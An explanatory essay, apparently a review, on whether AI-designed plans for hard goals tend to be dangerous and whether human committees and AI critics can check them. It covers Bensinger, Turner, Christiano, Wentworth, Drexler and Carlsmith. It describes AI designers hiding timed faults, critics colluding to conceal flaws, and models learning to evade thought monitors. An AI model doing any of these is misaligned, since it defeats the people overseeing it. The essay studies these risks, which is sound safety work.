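Ngo said that this describes what a very capable general planner would do with almost any task. He was asking whether the first AI able to do a given task would have to be dangerous. Another commenter thought that any AI able to do a hard enough task could also think of ways to betray its makers, but admitted that nobody knows how hard the task would have to be.

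An objection to Bensinger's essay helps show what the threshold depends on. One commenter asked why deadly plans should dominate a collection that favours short plans, since a plan that first takes over the world might well be longer than one that just builds the emulation. If each extra bit of length halves a plan's chance of coming up, and the takeover adds ten bits, the takeover plan is 1,024 times less likely to come up than the plan without it.

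Knowing that the plan worked shifts these odds by an amount that depends on the goal. If the modest plan works half the time and the takeover always works, the odds shift only by a factor of two, and the modest plan is still about 500 times more likely. If the modest plan works one time in a million, the takeover becomes almost 1,000 times more likely. So Bensinger's conclusion holds for goals that modest plans almost always fail to reach. He says he means sufficiently difficult goals, but he does not show that brain emulation is one of them. A large research programme might achieve it by ordinary means over several decades.

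Another commenter agreed that most short working plans would be terrible, but thought the argument was mostly circular. Such a plan would probably read "run this sketchy python program on your cluster, then do what it says". The program would be a very powerful AI, so the plan would be dangerous only because it contained a dangerous AI. Bensinger replied that this merely adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. That is a fair answer about pressing the button, since everyone still dies. But the extra step matters a good deal when people choose among plans, because anyone who reads that instruction has an easy reason to refuse.

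A commenter also noted that people have carried out many plans and none has killed everyone. When people built the atomic bomb, they checked beforehand that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The commenter expected that people and slightly superhuman AIs, working with the usual scientific reviews, would be about as safe as science has been. This seems right if the AIs are only slightly superhuman and the reviewers can follow the work.

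### Do trained systems resemble random draws?

No real generator could find a working plan by drawing sequences at random. A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need about 40 trillion years to get through 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Any generator that finds a working plan must be strongly biased toward some sequences, and that bias also influences which working plan it finds.

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the origins of instrumental convergence, replies to Bensinger in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He says the usual instrumental convergence thesis is about an AI's goals, while Bensinger's claim is about plans, that most of those that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls Bensinger's claim "success-conditioned convergence".

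A claim about "most plans" depends on how likely each plan is to be picked. Bensinger weights plans by length. Turner objects that this weighting already assumes something about how an AI selects plans, so it cannot show that the danger is independent of the AI. An AI with an aversion to lying will choose a different plan from an AI that hates people, even for the same task.

Turner agrees that the world limits what any planner can do. Suppose the most effective plan for some goal would succeed 90% of the time and the most effective safe plan 60% of the time. Researchers call the difference an alignment tax. The world determines the size of the difference, but how the AI chooses determines whether it picks the safe plan. The danger is entirely in the task only when no safe plan exists. Turner's example of such a task is torturing everyone forever, and he notes that Bensinger does not claim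 brain emulation is like that.

A commenter answered Turner with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because almost no arrangement of the particles is that uneven. In principle, a device could trap more by tracking the particles and opening and shutting the door at the right moments. But the rarity of uneven arrangements is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person fails. In the same way, "most working plans kill people" might be a good first explanation of why real projects would go wrong, even if a better way of choosing plans is possible. The commenter did not claim to know whether the two cases are alike, and thought Turner had not settled it either.

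Developers start training a language model by making an enormous number of small corrections, each of which pushes the model toward text that somebody wrote. This is the main reason to expect its plans to look like human plans rather than plans picked at random. When someone asks such a model how to cure a disease, it tends to answer much as a review article would. Bensinger worries about plans for work that no review article covers. He notes that in new science, nearly everything developers want from an AI lies outside the conditions in which they trained it.

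The researcher Quintin Pope argued in the comments on Bensinger's essay that any learning process, human or artificial, can be described as a random draw with some weighting. A prediction of disaster therefore needs specific claims about the weighting and how it differs from the human one. Others replied that any difference is enough, since an arbitrary weighting is unlikely to favour the plans that people would favour. Pope answered that people's minds also differ from one another without making them mortal enemies, and that training on human writing gives networks somewhat human tendencies. He thought the evidence slightly or moderately favoured the view that networks and brains are similar, but did not justify an extreme view either way.

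Another participant went further and called language models "extremely human", since they learn from human thought and pick up many human biases. He did not conclude that they are safe, because two minds can share the same picture of the world and still want to kill each other. When an opponent suggested that a language model would be stranger than alien children raised in an orphanage on Earth with only television, video games and the internet, he replied that it was hard to tell.

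Bensinger had tried to answer the argument from human data in advance. He wrote that a system can predict people without being like a person, just as it can predict clouds without being a cloud. If imitating people ever made a system able to invent brain emulation, he expected that system to be an alien process that is good at imitation and perhaps at much else. He was not sure systems like GPT could get that far.

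One commenter suggested that people could use such a predictor safely by asking it how a person would pursue the goal, instead of asking it to achieve the goal, and then following that plan. The plans would be more human, but perhaps no better than those people can already make. More ambitiously, people could ask it to predict what a thousand good researchers would write after 50 years of work. The result could contain no inhuman step and still go well beyond what anyone can do today. Nobody knows whether a predictor would stay accurate so far from its training data.

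Drexler's reply is to divide the work into bounded tasks. To get a brain emulation, for example, a laboratory might first ask for a better microscope, then for a model of one type of neuron. If each request is easy enough for a modest plan to work, adding a takeover makes the plan longer but barely more likely to succeed, as in the calculation where the modest plan worked half the time. But it is unclear whether every step toward a superhuman goal can be that easy. If one step requires an insight that nobody has had, the problem returns at that step.

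### Training on success

In the 2021 conversation, Ngo drew some comfort from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had trained to predict text, because it could do some reasoning without being very agentic. He said he would have been much less optimistic if models had needed training on tasks in complex environments before they could reason. Yudkowsky suspected that merely making such models larger would not lead to true general intelligence.

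By 2025 and 2026 developers were adding a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks such as mathematics, programming and long jobs on a computer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The situation Ngo described has only partly arrived, because models still learn from text first and could reason to some extent before this training. But much of the recent improvement comes from the kind of training that would have made him less optimistic.

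Reinforcement learning also makes Bensinger's thought experiment more realistic, because it favours plans that succeeded over plans that failed. But it starts from the plans a model would propose after learning from human writing, and these have a human slant that plans drawn at random by length lack.

That slant toward human-like plans lasts longer on easy tasks and can fade quickly on tasks that ordinary plans almost never solve. Suppose one plan in 1,000 involves some ruthless shortcut that always works, while ordinary plans work one time in 100. If training keeps only the successes and the model then imitates them, the share of ruthless plans rises to about 9% after one round and 91% after two. If ordinary plans work half the time instead, the share is still only about 0.4% after two rounds. Real training is much messier, but the same pressure applies.

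This helps Bensinger's case against those who rely on human data, since the data may have the least influence on the problems that people most want solved. Turner similarly calls it a valid conjecture that optimising hard for success will, by default, produce a way of choosing plans that favours dangerous ones, partly because there are so many of them. But he treats this as a claim about the AI and its training, so developers may be able to do something about it.

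They can, for instance, penalise ruthless shortcuts whenever they notice them. In the example above, a penalty that removes nine out of ten ruthless plans in each round would leave their share below 1% after the first round and at about 9% after the second. The share would still grow, but more slowly, and the ruthless plans left would be the ones whose faults were hardest to see. Most of these tasks also have the definite end that Drexler relies on, such as a correct proof or a working program, but this gives less protection as tasks get longer and the model gets more freedom in how it does them.

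Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this sort of failure to birth control in their 2025 book about the risk of extinction from AI. Evolution favoured people who had children, and people then invented ways to have sex without having them. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, notes that people still want children. It also considers an extreme case in which developers tell AI agents to prevent a takeover by any means they choose, so that the agents could themselves take over. The agents would have learned to follow instructions while they had little power, and developers would be relying on them to keep doing so with almost unlimited power. The reply considers it at least plausible that ordinary training methods would be enough to ensure this. Tests on agents with little power could provide evidence for or against that, but they could not show how the agents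 would behave with far more power.

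## A nanotechnology design that people must check before use

Nobody can safely test how an agent would behave with almost unlimited power, so people who want its help have good reason to read its plans before anyone acts on them. Yudkowsky's usual example of such a plan is the design for a nanosystem, a set of machines that are built from individual molecules and could, in some cases, copy themselves. He favours it because theorists have worked out roughly what such machines could do, although nobody can build them yet. Drexler wrote the best-known technical book on the subject.

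Suppose a laboratory asks a very capable AI for a nanosystem that could carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's placeholder for the act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train large models. He does not recommend this, and he says it slightly overstates the power the real task would take. The AI returns a file with DNA sequences to order from a supplier, instructions for mixing the resulting proteins, and a description of the machines that would then assemble themselves. The laboratory forbids anyone to order the DNA until a committee of its best scientists has read and approved the file.

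### What the committee could see

Several points in Yudkowsky's 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI keeps on its website, concern what such a committee could achieve. In point 28, he argues that an AI better than people at chemistry would search through designs that no committee member would have thought of, and that the members could not go through all of them or foresee what each would do. In point 29, he argues that the approved machines would act on weather, soil and human bodies, which nobody fully understands, so a scientist who followed every line of the file would still be guessing about some of the consequences.

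Yudkowsky goes further in point 30, arguing that if people cannot carry out a pivotal act today, an AI that can must have worked out something about the world that people do not know. The committee therefore could not work out all the results from its own knowledge. He accepts that people could fully predict the effects of some AIs' actions, but thinks such an AI would have to be much weaker than humans in the relevant domain. He adds that nobody could fully predict an untrustworthy human of equal intelligence who was trying to fool them. He concludes that no output of a very capable AI is both strong enough to save the world and checkable by people beforehand.

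In point 36, Yudkowsky imagines showing a thirteenth-century reader correct drawings of an air conditioner. She can trace every pipe, but she cannot tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody of her time knows. He uses the example mainly to make a point about human minds, which people also understand poorly and which are open to illusion, hypnosis and mania. A machine might influence its operators in ways they would not understand even if they watched it happen. If he is right, the committee members cannot assume that their judgment is neutral, because the file they are reviewing could influence it.

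Point 30 moves quickly from what people do not know to what they cannot check, but the file could include the missing fact. A tutor could teach the thirteenth-century reader that a gas warms when compressed and cools when it expands. The reader could also have the machine built and hold her hand in front of it to feel whether it cools the air.

That would prove that the air conditioner cools, but not that it does nothing else. Around 1930, engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because these gases don't burn or poison people. Anyone with a refrigerator could confirm that they worked, but chemists didn't discover until the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer.

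A hidden effect could also be deliberate. In Yudkowsky's story of how nanomachines might kill everyone, the machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and attack when a timer runs out. A trial in a sealed beaker would end before then. The committee could refuse any design with a timer, but only if it could recognise one among parts that no human designed. Yudkowsky also stresses that people learn from failed trials only if they survive them.

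### Is checking easier than making?

Christiano replied to the list within weeks, in an essay on where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. He thought the claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in nearly every area of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing one. He had in mind work like AI-written alignment research as much as nanomachines, and he disliked the idea of a pivotal act.

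He also doubted the scenario behind the example. He expected that before any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would already have transformed human research, unless they had killed people in more ordinary ways. On that view, the committee would have better instruments and simulations than today's chemists, and years of experience with similar designs, so the capability gap would be much narrower.

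John Wentworth thinks this is the main point on which he and Christiano differ. People often get the idea that checking is easy from puzzles such as guessing a password, where the answer is slow to find and quick to confirm. Wentworth objected that computer scientists define this class of problems by how easily people can check the answers. Outside it, checking an answer can be harder than finding one. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

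Christiano answered by comparing the problem to measuring a pile of sand. If he asks for a pile more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he will need very precise instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether a program stops can ask for one that obviously does.

The committee could do the same with the nanosystem, but Wentworth pointed out that this works badly against an opponent searching for designs that fool the judge. With each refusal, the designer also learns something about what the judge notices. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if developers train an AI against a tool that detects its dangerous thoughts, they get partly safer thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect.

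Wentworth thought reviewers find it easier to judge a scientific paper than to write one only because nobody expects them to catch every error. He said almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either. He argued that delegating work to AI requires a meaningful chance of catching a fault, not certainty.

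That is a good answer for most research. If a reviewer misses a mistake in a paper about batteries, someone will probably find it when the battery fails, and the laboratory can fix it. But it is a poor answer for the nanosystem if a single undetected mistake could leave no chance to fix it.

Christiano's other reply is more useful to the committee. He argues that although it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program is secure, a particular hole is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. If the explanation is hard to follow, the person who found the hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could understand the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. So the scientists may not need to find the flaw in the nanosystem themselves, as long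 as someone else finds it and explains it to them.

Wentworth was not reassured, because he thought that if people cannot recognise some faults even after an explanation, they would rarely notice that such faults exist, so a lack of examples proves little. He pointed to juries, which often go wrong even though a lawyer on each side is paid to expose the other's mistakes. Christiano suggested looking for faults that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, to see how the difficulty grows.

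The two men had already argued about real air conditioners. A portable unit with a single hose blows hot indoor air out of the window, and warm outdoor air leaks into the house to replace it. Official efficiency ratings for single-hose units are only 20 to 30% lower than for two-hose units. The dispute led to a 2022 plan to test the machines, *Preregistration*, in which Wentworth found that 80% of the rating's weight goes to conditions where the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so the leak hardly matters. He cites an estimate that a unit rated 20 to 30% lower would provide roughly no useful cooling when the difference is 15°F.

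He thinks this is normal. He says that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he had overlooked. For example, a desk and screen at slightly the wrong height give him a sore neck hours later, and by then he does not connect the two.

Wentworth's critics answer that he has changed the question, because Christiano claimed only that checking is easier than making. A buyer can tell a comfortable chair from an uncomfortable one far more easily than he can build either. Wentworth replies that easy checks on most properties don't help much. If people's survival depends on even one property of an AI that they cannot verify, they cannot safely hand over the work of securing it. The air conditioner example partly supports both positions. Many buyers probably missed the fault, but one determined person found the weakness in the rating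 by reading how the test worked.

### How much an approval is worth

Suppose a share d of the designs that reach the committee are dangerous. The committee rejects a dangerous design with probability t and passes a safe one with probability s. Among the designs it approves, the dangerous share is

d(1 − t) / [d(1 − t) + (1 − d)s].

The top line is the dangerous designs that get through, and the bottom line is everything that gets through.

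| Dangerous share of proposals (d) | Chance of rejecting a dangerous one (t) | Chance of passing a safe one (s) | Dangerous share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 6% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 90% | 1% |

If 990 of 1,000 designs are dangerous, a committee that judges nine in ten correctly will reject 891 of the dangerous ones and approve 99. It will also approve nine of the ten safe ones, so 99 of the 108 approved designs will be dangerous. Its approval is therefore little assurance of safety, even though its judgments are usually right. If it reviews designs until it approves one, it will review about nine on average, and the one it approves will be dangerous 92% of the time.

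A committee that catches only half the dangerous designs does far better when just 10% of the proposals are dangerous than when most are. The argument about working plans picked at random therefore matters a great deal, because Bensinger claims that d, the share of proposals that are dangerous, is close to one for very hard goals. People who expect trained systems to inherit human planning habits dispute this.

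Yudkowsky expects t to be too low to help if the design relies on facts the committee doesn't know, especially if the AI wants the design approved. Wentworth also expects a low t for any property the committee doesn't know to look for. Christiano thinks t can be high, partly because other systems can point out the faults, and he expects the gap between designer and judge to grow more slowly than Yudkowsky does.

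There is less debate about s, but that is where a committee's caution does harm. Members who reject everything they do not fully understand can push t close to one. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, they would also reject every safe design strong enough to matter, because they would not fully understand those either. Christiano's sand-pile answer could avoid this problem if the designer can usually produce a clearer version that still works.

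The formula treats t as a fixed number, but t depends on who made the design. A committee might catch 90% of accidental faults but only half of those a clever designer had hidden. If half the designs are dangerous, that change alone raises the dangerous share of approved designs from 10% to 36%.

### Judging research that an AI wrote

People may face a similar decision well before anyone designs a nanosystem, because laboratories hope to use AI to do AI safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes one such plan. Developers would build agents that can do experimental safety work and confirm that they are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents would then help write the safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, for each new generation of agents. Each time, somebody would have to decide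 whether to accept an argument that AI helped write.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through it, or by looking into its authors' reputations and the review it went through. Most judgements combine the two. A detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that the man could invent so much detail without contradicting himself. The same story would be almost no evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence, because it could invent that much detail and keep it consistent.

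The committee might trust a file of a million consistent details if its own chemists had written it, because people who make honest mistakes usually leave signs of them. To trust an AI's file as much, it would need evidence that the AI was not trying to mislead it. Carlsmith suggests that researchers can look for such evidence by studying how a system behaves as they move it from tasks they can judge to harder ones, and by examining its internal workings. But a scheming system could behave well on purpose during the studies, so the evidence is weakest when the AI is in fact trying to mislead the committee.

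Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Normal science has no single number to raise, but people can check it with experiments and mathematics, and they have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. People have to evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, mostly by thinking about it, and they have agreed much less about which work is good.

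*Can we safely automate alignment research?* defines conceptual research by how others can judge the work, however much insight it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity required extraordinary conceptual thought, but it counts as normal science because astronomers could test it. Much AI safety research is also normal science in this sense, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating it. He would use the results to improve people's ability to judge the rest.

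The nanosystem falls partly into each of the last two kinds. Experiments can test whether the machines assemble correctly, but whether they would do anything else over 20 years in a world full of people is closer to a forecasting question. Carlsmith's hope also concerns a smaller gap in ability than the one the committee faces. He mainly asks whether people can evaluate work at the level of the best human researchers. For work far beyond that level, he imagines low-paid online workers judging new string theory research, with the task split into small pieces and AIs debating the considerations in front of them. He thinks this would be hard to make work, and that string theorists judging superhuman string theory might be no better off.

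*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Such proposals have no answer key, so the paper used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from one to five, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check whether a preference was reliable, Baig and colleagues compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

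Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement across all the revised judgements was 49%. It reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the revised comparisons. To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%.

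These figures do not measure t, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research, and the researchers could agree and all be wrong. They were also comparing ideas before anyone had run the experiments, which is harder than checking a finished result, but the AI had no reason to trick them. Despite these limits, the low agreement weakens the hope that experts can quickly read an AI's plan and judge whether it is sound. The confident judgements were better, so the committee might do better to approve a plan only when its members feel sure, though this would lower s because they will seldom be sure.

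### Whether other AIs can catch what people miss

Drexler's critics could help in the way Christiano described, by finding faults and explaining them to people who would not have found them alone. In principle, using several critics can make the approved plans much safer. Suppose each critic catches 90% of dangerous designs and passes 90% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If 99% of designs are dangerous and the committee approves only designs that all four critics pass, the dangerous share of approved plans falls from 99% to about 1.5%. The critics would also reject about a third of the safe designs.

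But adding more critics helps little if they all make the same mistakes. If 5% of dangerous designs contain a fault that no critic can see, at least 83% of the approved designs will be dangerous, no matter how many critics the committee consults.

Current models are weak critics of research proposals. On the 92 pairs that experts judged with 77% agreement, Fable 5, an Anthropic model, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, and the other models tested scored close to chance. Several of these were among the strongest available in August 2026 at long practical tasks. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order in which a model saw two proposals, the probability it assigned to each shifted by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. A committee could correct for some of these biases.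 Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, so later models may well improve.

Better critics wouldn't help if they kept quiet, and Yudkowsky argues in point 35 of the list on the MIRI site that sufficiently intelligent ones would. He imagines a nanosystem designer that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and a checker that secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about how the designer works, it does better by approving the design than by reporting it. In a simpler version, the designer hides code in the nanosystem for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two. A superhuman checker would see the code and understand the offer, but the people on the committee wouldn't notice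 either.

His point 34 extends this to larger groups. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people cannot reason reliably about what such systems will do and so cannot take part in the agreement.

Drexler answered this kind of argument in 2022 by reviving a section of his 2019 report, which he later adapted again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested superintelligent system, and answers that collusion gets harder as there are more actors and as they differ more in abilities, knowledge, situation and role. The laboratory could assign some systems to find faults in the design and others to find faults in the reviews. It could also show the file to models from other developers that have never exchanged a message with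 the designer.

Suppose 20 critics have all noticed a hidden fault, and each has a 90% chance of concealing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 88%. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 10%. Drexler's conditions are meant to keep the critics' decisions independent. Yudkowsky argues that very intelligent critics can work out each other's reasoning without exchanging messages, so they will all make the same decision.

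In the comments on Drexler's 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that there is a certain hubris in expecting to make 20 much smarter entities betray each other when they would all do better by cooperating. Drexler did not accept this as an argument against his proposal. He said that researchers were dismissing promising approaches over worries about collusion, and that justifying this would take something like a theorem, not general talk about smart entities. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody would produce a formal proof. He wrote that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would betray each other, but that people can only choose from the systems that current training produces.

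Another participant suggested giving some critics goals directly opposed to the designer's. Suppose two AIs each value ruling the universe at 1 and anything else at 0. If people shut both down, each gets 0. If the AIs kill everyone and toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, so both gain by cooperating against people even though they want different things. But if each valued the other's victory at −1, the coin toss would be worth 0, the same as being shut down, and they would gain nothing by cooperating. Yudkowsky accepted that exact opposites might have a reason to betray each other, but he said that building them would take far more control over an AI's goals than anyone has.

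Christiano had objected earlier that Yudkowsky focused too much on what the AIs would want. Developers can train critics by selecting for those that raise objections people find compelling, and keep searching until they find one that exposes the fault. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires both that AIs cooperate and that the things people can reward in training fail to produce useful critics. Christiano's reply is strong where people can confirm an objection once they hear it, because then they can reward the critic for making it. If people cannot understand a fault even after the best explanation, they cannot tell a good objection from a false alarm, and the training gives the critic no reason to mention it.

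Drexler's deeper disagreement is about what a critic is. He avoids the word "superintelligences" because it suggests minds with interests of their own, and prefers to describe systems that perform particular tasks at a superintelligent level. A critic that reads one file, lists its faults and then stops has no use for the half a universe in Yudkowsky's deal, which requires both systems to have goals that reach far into the future. Drexler pointed out that developers train language models mainly to predict text, which gives them knowledge and the ability to imitate agents without giving them an agent's goals. By 2026 developers were also training models on success at long tasks, so his point about prediction now covers a smaller share of their training.

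Someone else working on a similar design found Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully arranged groups of systems. But he sided with Yudkowsky about two systems debating each other without further constraints, where he expected collusion to become almost certain as the systems became more capable. If he is right, the committee's safety would depend heavily on the number and arrangement of its critics.

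Yudkowsky told Drexler he could believe that people might get relatively weak AIs not to cooperate with each other. The deal in point 35 requires each side to verify the other's commitment, and he says that human-level intelligences cannot do this. But he asked what anyone would do with weak AIs that would stop somebody else from building strong ones six months later.

Drexler replied that these systems could still be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks on people's defences, as long as the tasks had limits on time and resources. People could use them to build strong defences before any hostile AI appeared, with the advantages of moving first and having far more material. He described this as bolting the table to the floor so that nobody could flip it. Whatever stronger systems then planned would have limited effect. A sceptic in the same discussion agreed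 that such systems would be enough but doubted that careful developers could build them before less careful ones built a single, more general system. He thought it might take a hundred times the resources.

If Drexler is right, the committee may never have to approve the enormous design. It would approve many smaller ones, such as a better sensor or a material for protective equipment, and could check most of them by experiment. Each would have a lower d and a higher t than a machine meant to destroy every GPU. But Drexler expects people to develop and deploy extremely powerful technology quickly, so the plan as a whole would still include some, and someone would have to judge its combined effects.

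Yudkowsky would rather not use AI critics for the nanosystem. He thinks people would be safer with one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and its single use, and never about its programmers, other AIs or any other minds. If it started to, an alarm would go off and the laboratory would end that line of research, because if the laboratory only interrupted the thought and carried on, a later one would eventually escape detection. A group of AIs trained to catch each other lying has to think about deception all the time, which he considers more dangerous than his own version, though he still expected his version to fail.

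## A fusion generator whose buyers never ask about misuse

The committee reading the nanosystem file at least suspects the design might be a trap. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), John Wentworth describes a design that does enormous harm without being a trap. He imagines asking GPT-N, a future successor to OpenAI's language models, for a cheap and simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage to power his house. He builds it, and it works as promised. He puts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean electricity.

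It didn't occur to him to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have said yes, but nothing else prompted it to mention the risk. With so many people using the design, somebody eventually works out how to do it, and then anyone with a garage can build a nuclear weapon.

GPT-N has no aim of its own in this story, and researchers who examined it for signs of deception would correctly find none. The danger is easy to understand once someone mentions it, unlike the danger in a protein sequence. If Wentworth's inventor had asked about misuse, he would almost certainly have kept the plans to himself. Because he didn't ask, he had almost no chance of rejecting the design.

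Wentworth considers this a more central kind of failure than an AI that hands over a booby-trapped plan or escapes while working on one. He thinks the hard part is posing the problem so that it captures what people want. The inventor wanted a generator that nobody could turn into a weapon, but he asked only for a generator. Wentworth thinks such omissions are normal, because people do not fully know their own wants and cannot work through all the consequences of a large change. Usually they lose some money or time and move on, but nobody can take back a published design. This also weakens the idea of keeping AI safe by limiting it to reversible actions, since sharing information is irreversible and an AI that never shares any is useless.

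Another researcher asked whether the AI mattered, since a human inventor could spend years on the same generator and make the same mistake. Wentworth more or less agreed. But if a system can design machines far outside what people know how to reason about, he thinks something must be equally good at noticing what is wrong with them. The other researcher thought inventors could reduce the problem by ordinary means, such as training in brainstorming unexpected consequences and hiring people to look for abuses, but that no one could eliminate it, because AI systems will overlook things too.

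### Who has to remember to ask

Wentworth compares a planner that only answers requests to a table saw, which is safe if its operator uses it safely. That is usually good enough for a saw, because anyone can see what the blade does. But people will get the most out of powerful AI on problems too complicated for them to understand, where the dangers are hardest to see. He compares this to a two-year-old playing on the saw. Some manufacturers now make saws that stop when the blade touches skin, and he would like AI developers to do something similar, so that designers think of the danger once and users don't have to think of it every time.

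One commenter replied that nothing is inherently safe, including a knife, and that the usual case for tool AI claims only that a tool would not work against its users, which removes one class of risk. Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by mistake until engineers put a little rubber wheel on the gear lever. He argued that relying on users is like rolling dice at every use, so some rolls will come up badly.

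The commenter pointed out that accidents have probably become rarer over the last few centuries, as people learned how they happen. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% in the first year. If it stays at 5%, the chance of a disaster within a century is more than 99%. If it halves every year, the chance that one ever happens is about 10%. So Wentworth's conclusion depends on whether people get better at asking questions faster than the designs get more dangerous. The historical record is weaker evidence for the commenter's point than it seems, because most people survived those accidents and could learn from them.

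A second commenter doubted that the dangerous uses of a powerful AI would be as close to the useful ones as those two levers were to each other. Wentworth offered a messier comparison, a cockpit full of switches and dials. Somebody writes down a combination that extends the flaps. The same combination also retracts the landing gear if one other switch is in the wrong position and it is between 4 and 5 pm on a Thursday. Whoever wrote the instructions hadn't noticed this, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

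### Asking what could go wrong

The inventor could have asked GPT-N a general question, such as "what could go wrong?", without having to think of bombs. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made a similar suggestion in the comments on *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022). In that post, Wentworth argued that an AI might wipe people out as a side effect of some large project without ever thinking about killing them, much as builders helped wipe out the Hawaii chaff flower. Shlegeris proposed asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of the action it had just recommended. He expected an AI to be able to answer correctly well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

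Wentworth saw three ways for this to fail, one of which was that large organisations might not ask about misuse. Ramana Kumar, another participant, thought they would, and he wanted the argument to address developers who make a serious effort.

The answer might also have nothing to do with the plan. Wentworth imagined someone typing Shlegeris's questions into GPT-3, which would continue with whatever text usually follows such questions on the internet. In his scenario, a colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Developers do not know how to train a model to find the answer in its own representation of the world and report it. Kumar noted that researchers are working on this problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Wentworth agreed that they were asking the right questions and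 that people would use a good solution if anyone found one.

His last objection applies even to a model that answers honestly. People can be happy with an outcome because they never notice the part that would upset them. A better question would cover unnoticed effects, but somebody has to think of it, and asking the AI which questions to ask raises the same problem.

This seems too pessimistic about the generator. Wentworth stipulates that GPT-N could have identified the danger, so a broad question like "What could go wrong?" has a fair chance of bringing it out. That question might still fail if the system replies only with engineering hazards such as leaks and fires. "What could someone who wanted to hurt people do with this?" would work better, and anyone who has read Wentworth's story would now ask it, but the next danger that buyers fail to ask about would probably be a different one.

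Asking the AI would not reveal some harms, because the AI has not foreseen them either. Leo Gao, also commenting on the 2022 post, divided these into harms the AI could have predicted if it had been careful and harms it would have missed however hard it tried. He thought the second kind was basically unavoidable, even with an AI that wanted exactly what people want.

### Requiring a list of risks

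If every proposal had to come with a list of its risks, the inventor wouldn't need to remember to ask about them. Wentworth prefers this kind of fix, which developers would only have to build in once. It would have saved the inventor if the list had a heading for misuse by other people.

But someone has to write the headings. In *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, an online discussion of a similar idea, one participant imagines an AI that designs a fusion reactor under instructions to limit radiation. A critic asks whether the instructions also cover toxic chemicals, waste heat, and magnets strong enough to disturb electronics. He also asks about stray nanobots, and about a second AI that the first might build to fill the universe with fusion reactors.

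With added headings, the system could list more risks than the company can investigate. Suppose it lists 400 and the company has time for 20. If nobody can tell which ones matter, the company has a 5% chance of investigating the one that will hurt people. The system could rank them by importance, but then the company relies on the system to judge what people care about, which is what the inventor had failed to put into words.

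The reply in that discussion was that people would ask for one subsystem at a time and check each of them. This should catch a faulty pump, but it could easily miss the risk of a bomb, which comes from what someone can do with the whole machine. A person could correctly approve the magnets, the fuel system and the power supply as sound and never consider the finished generator as a weapon.

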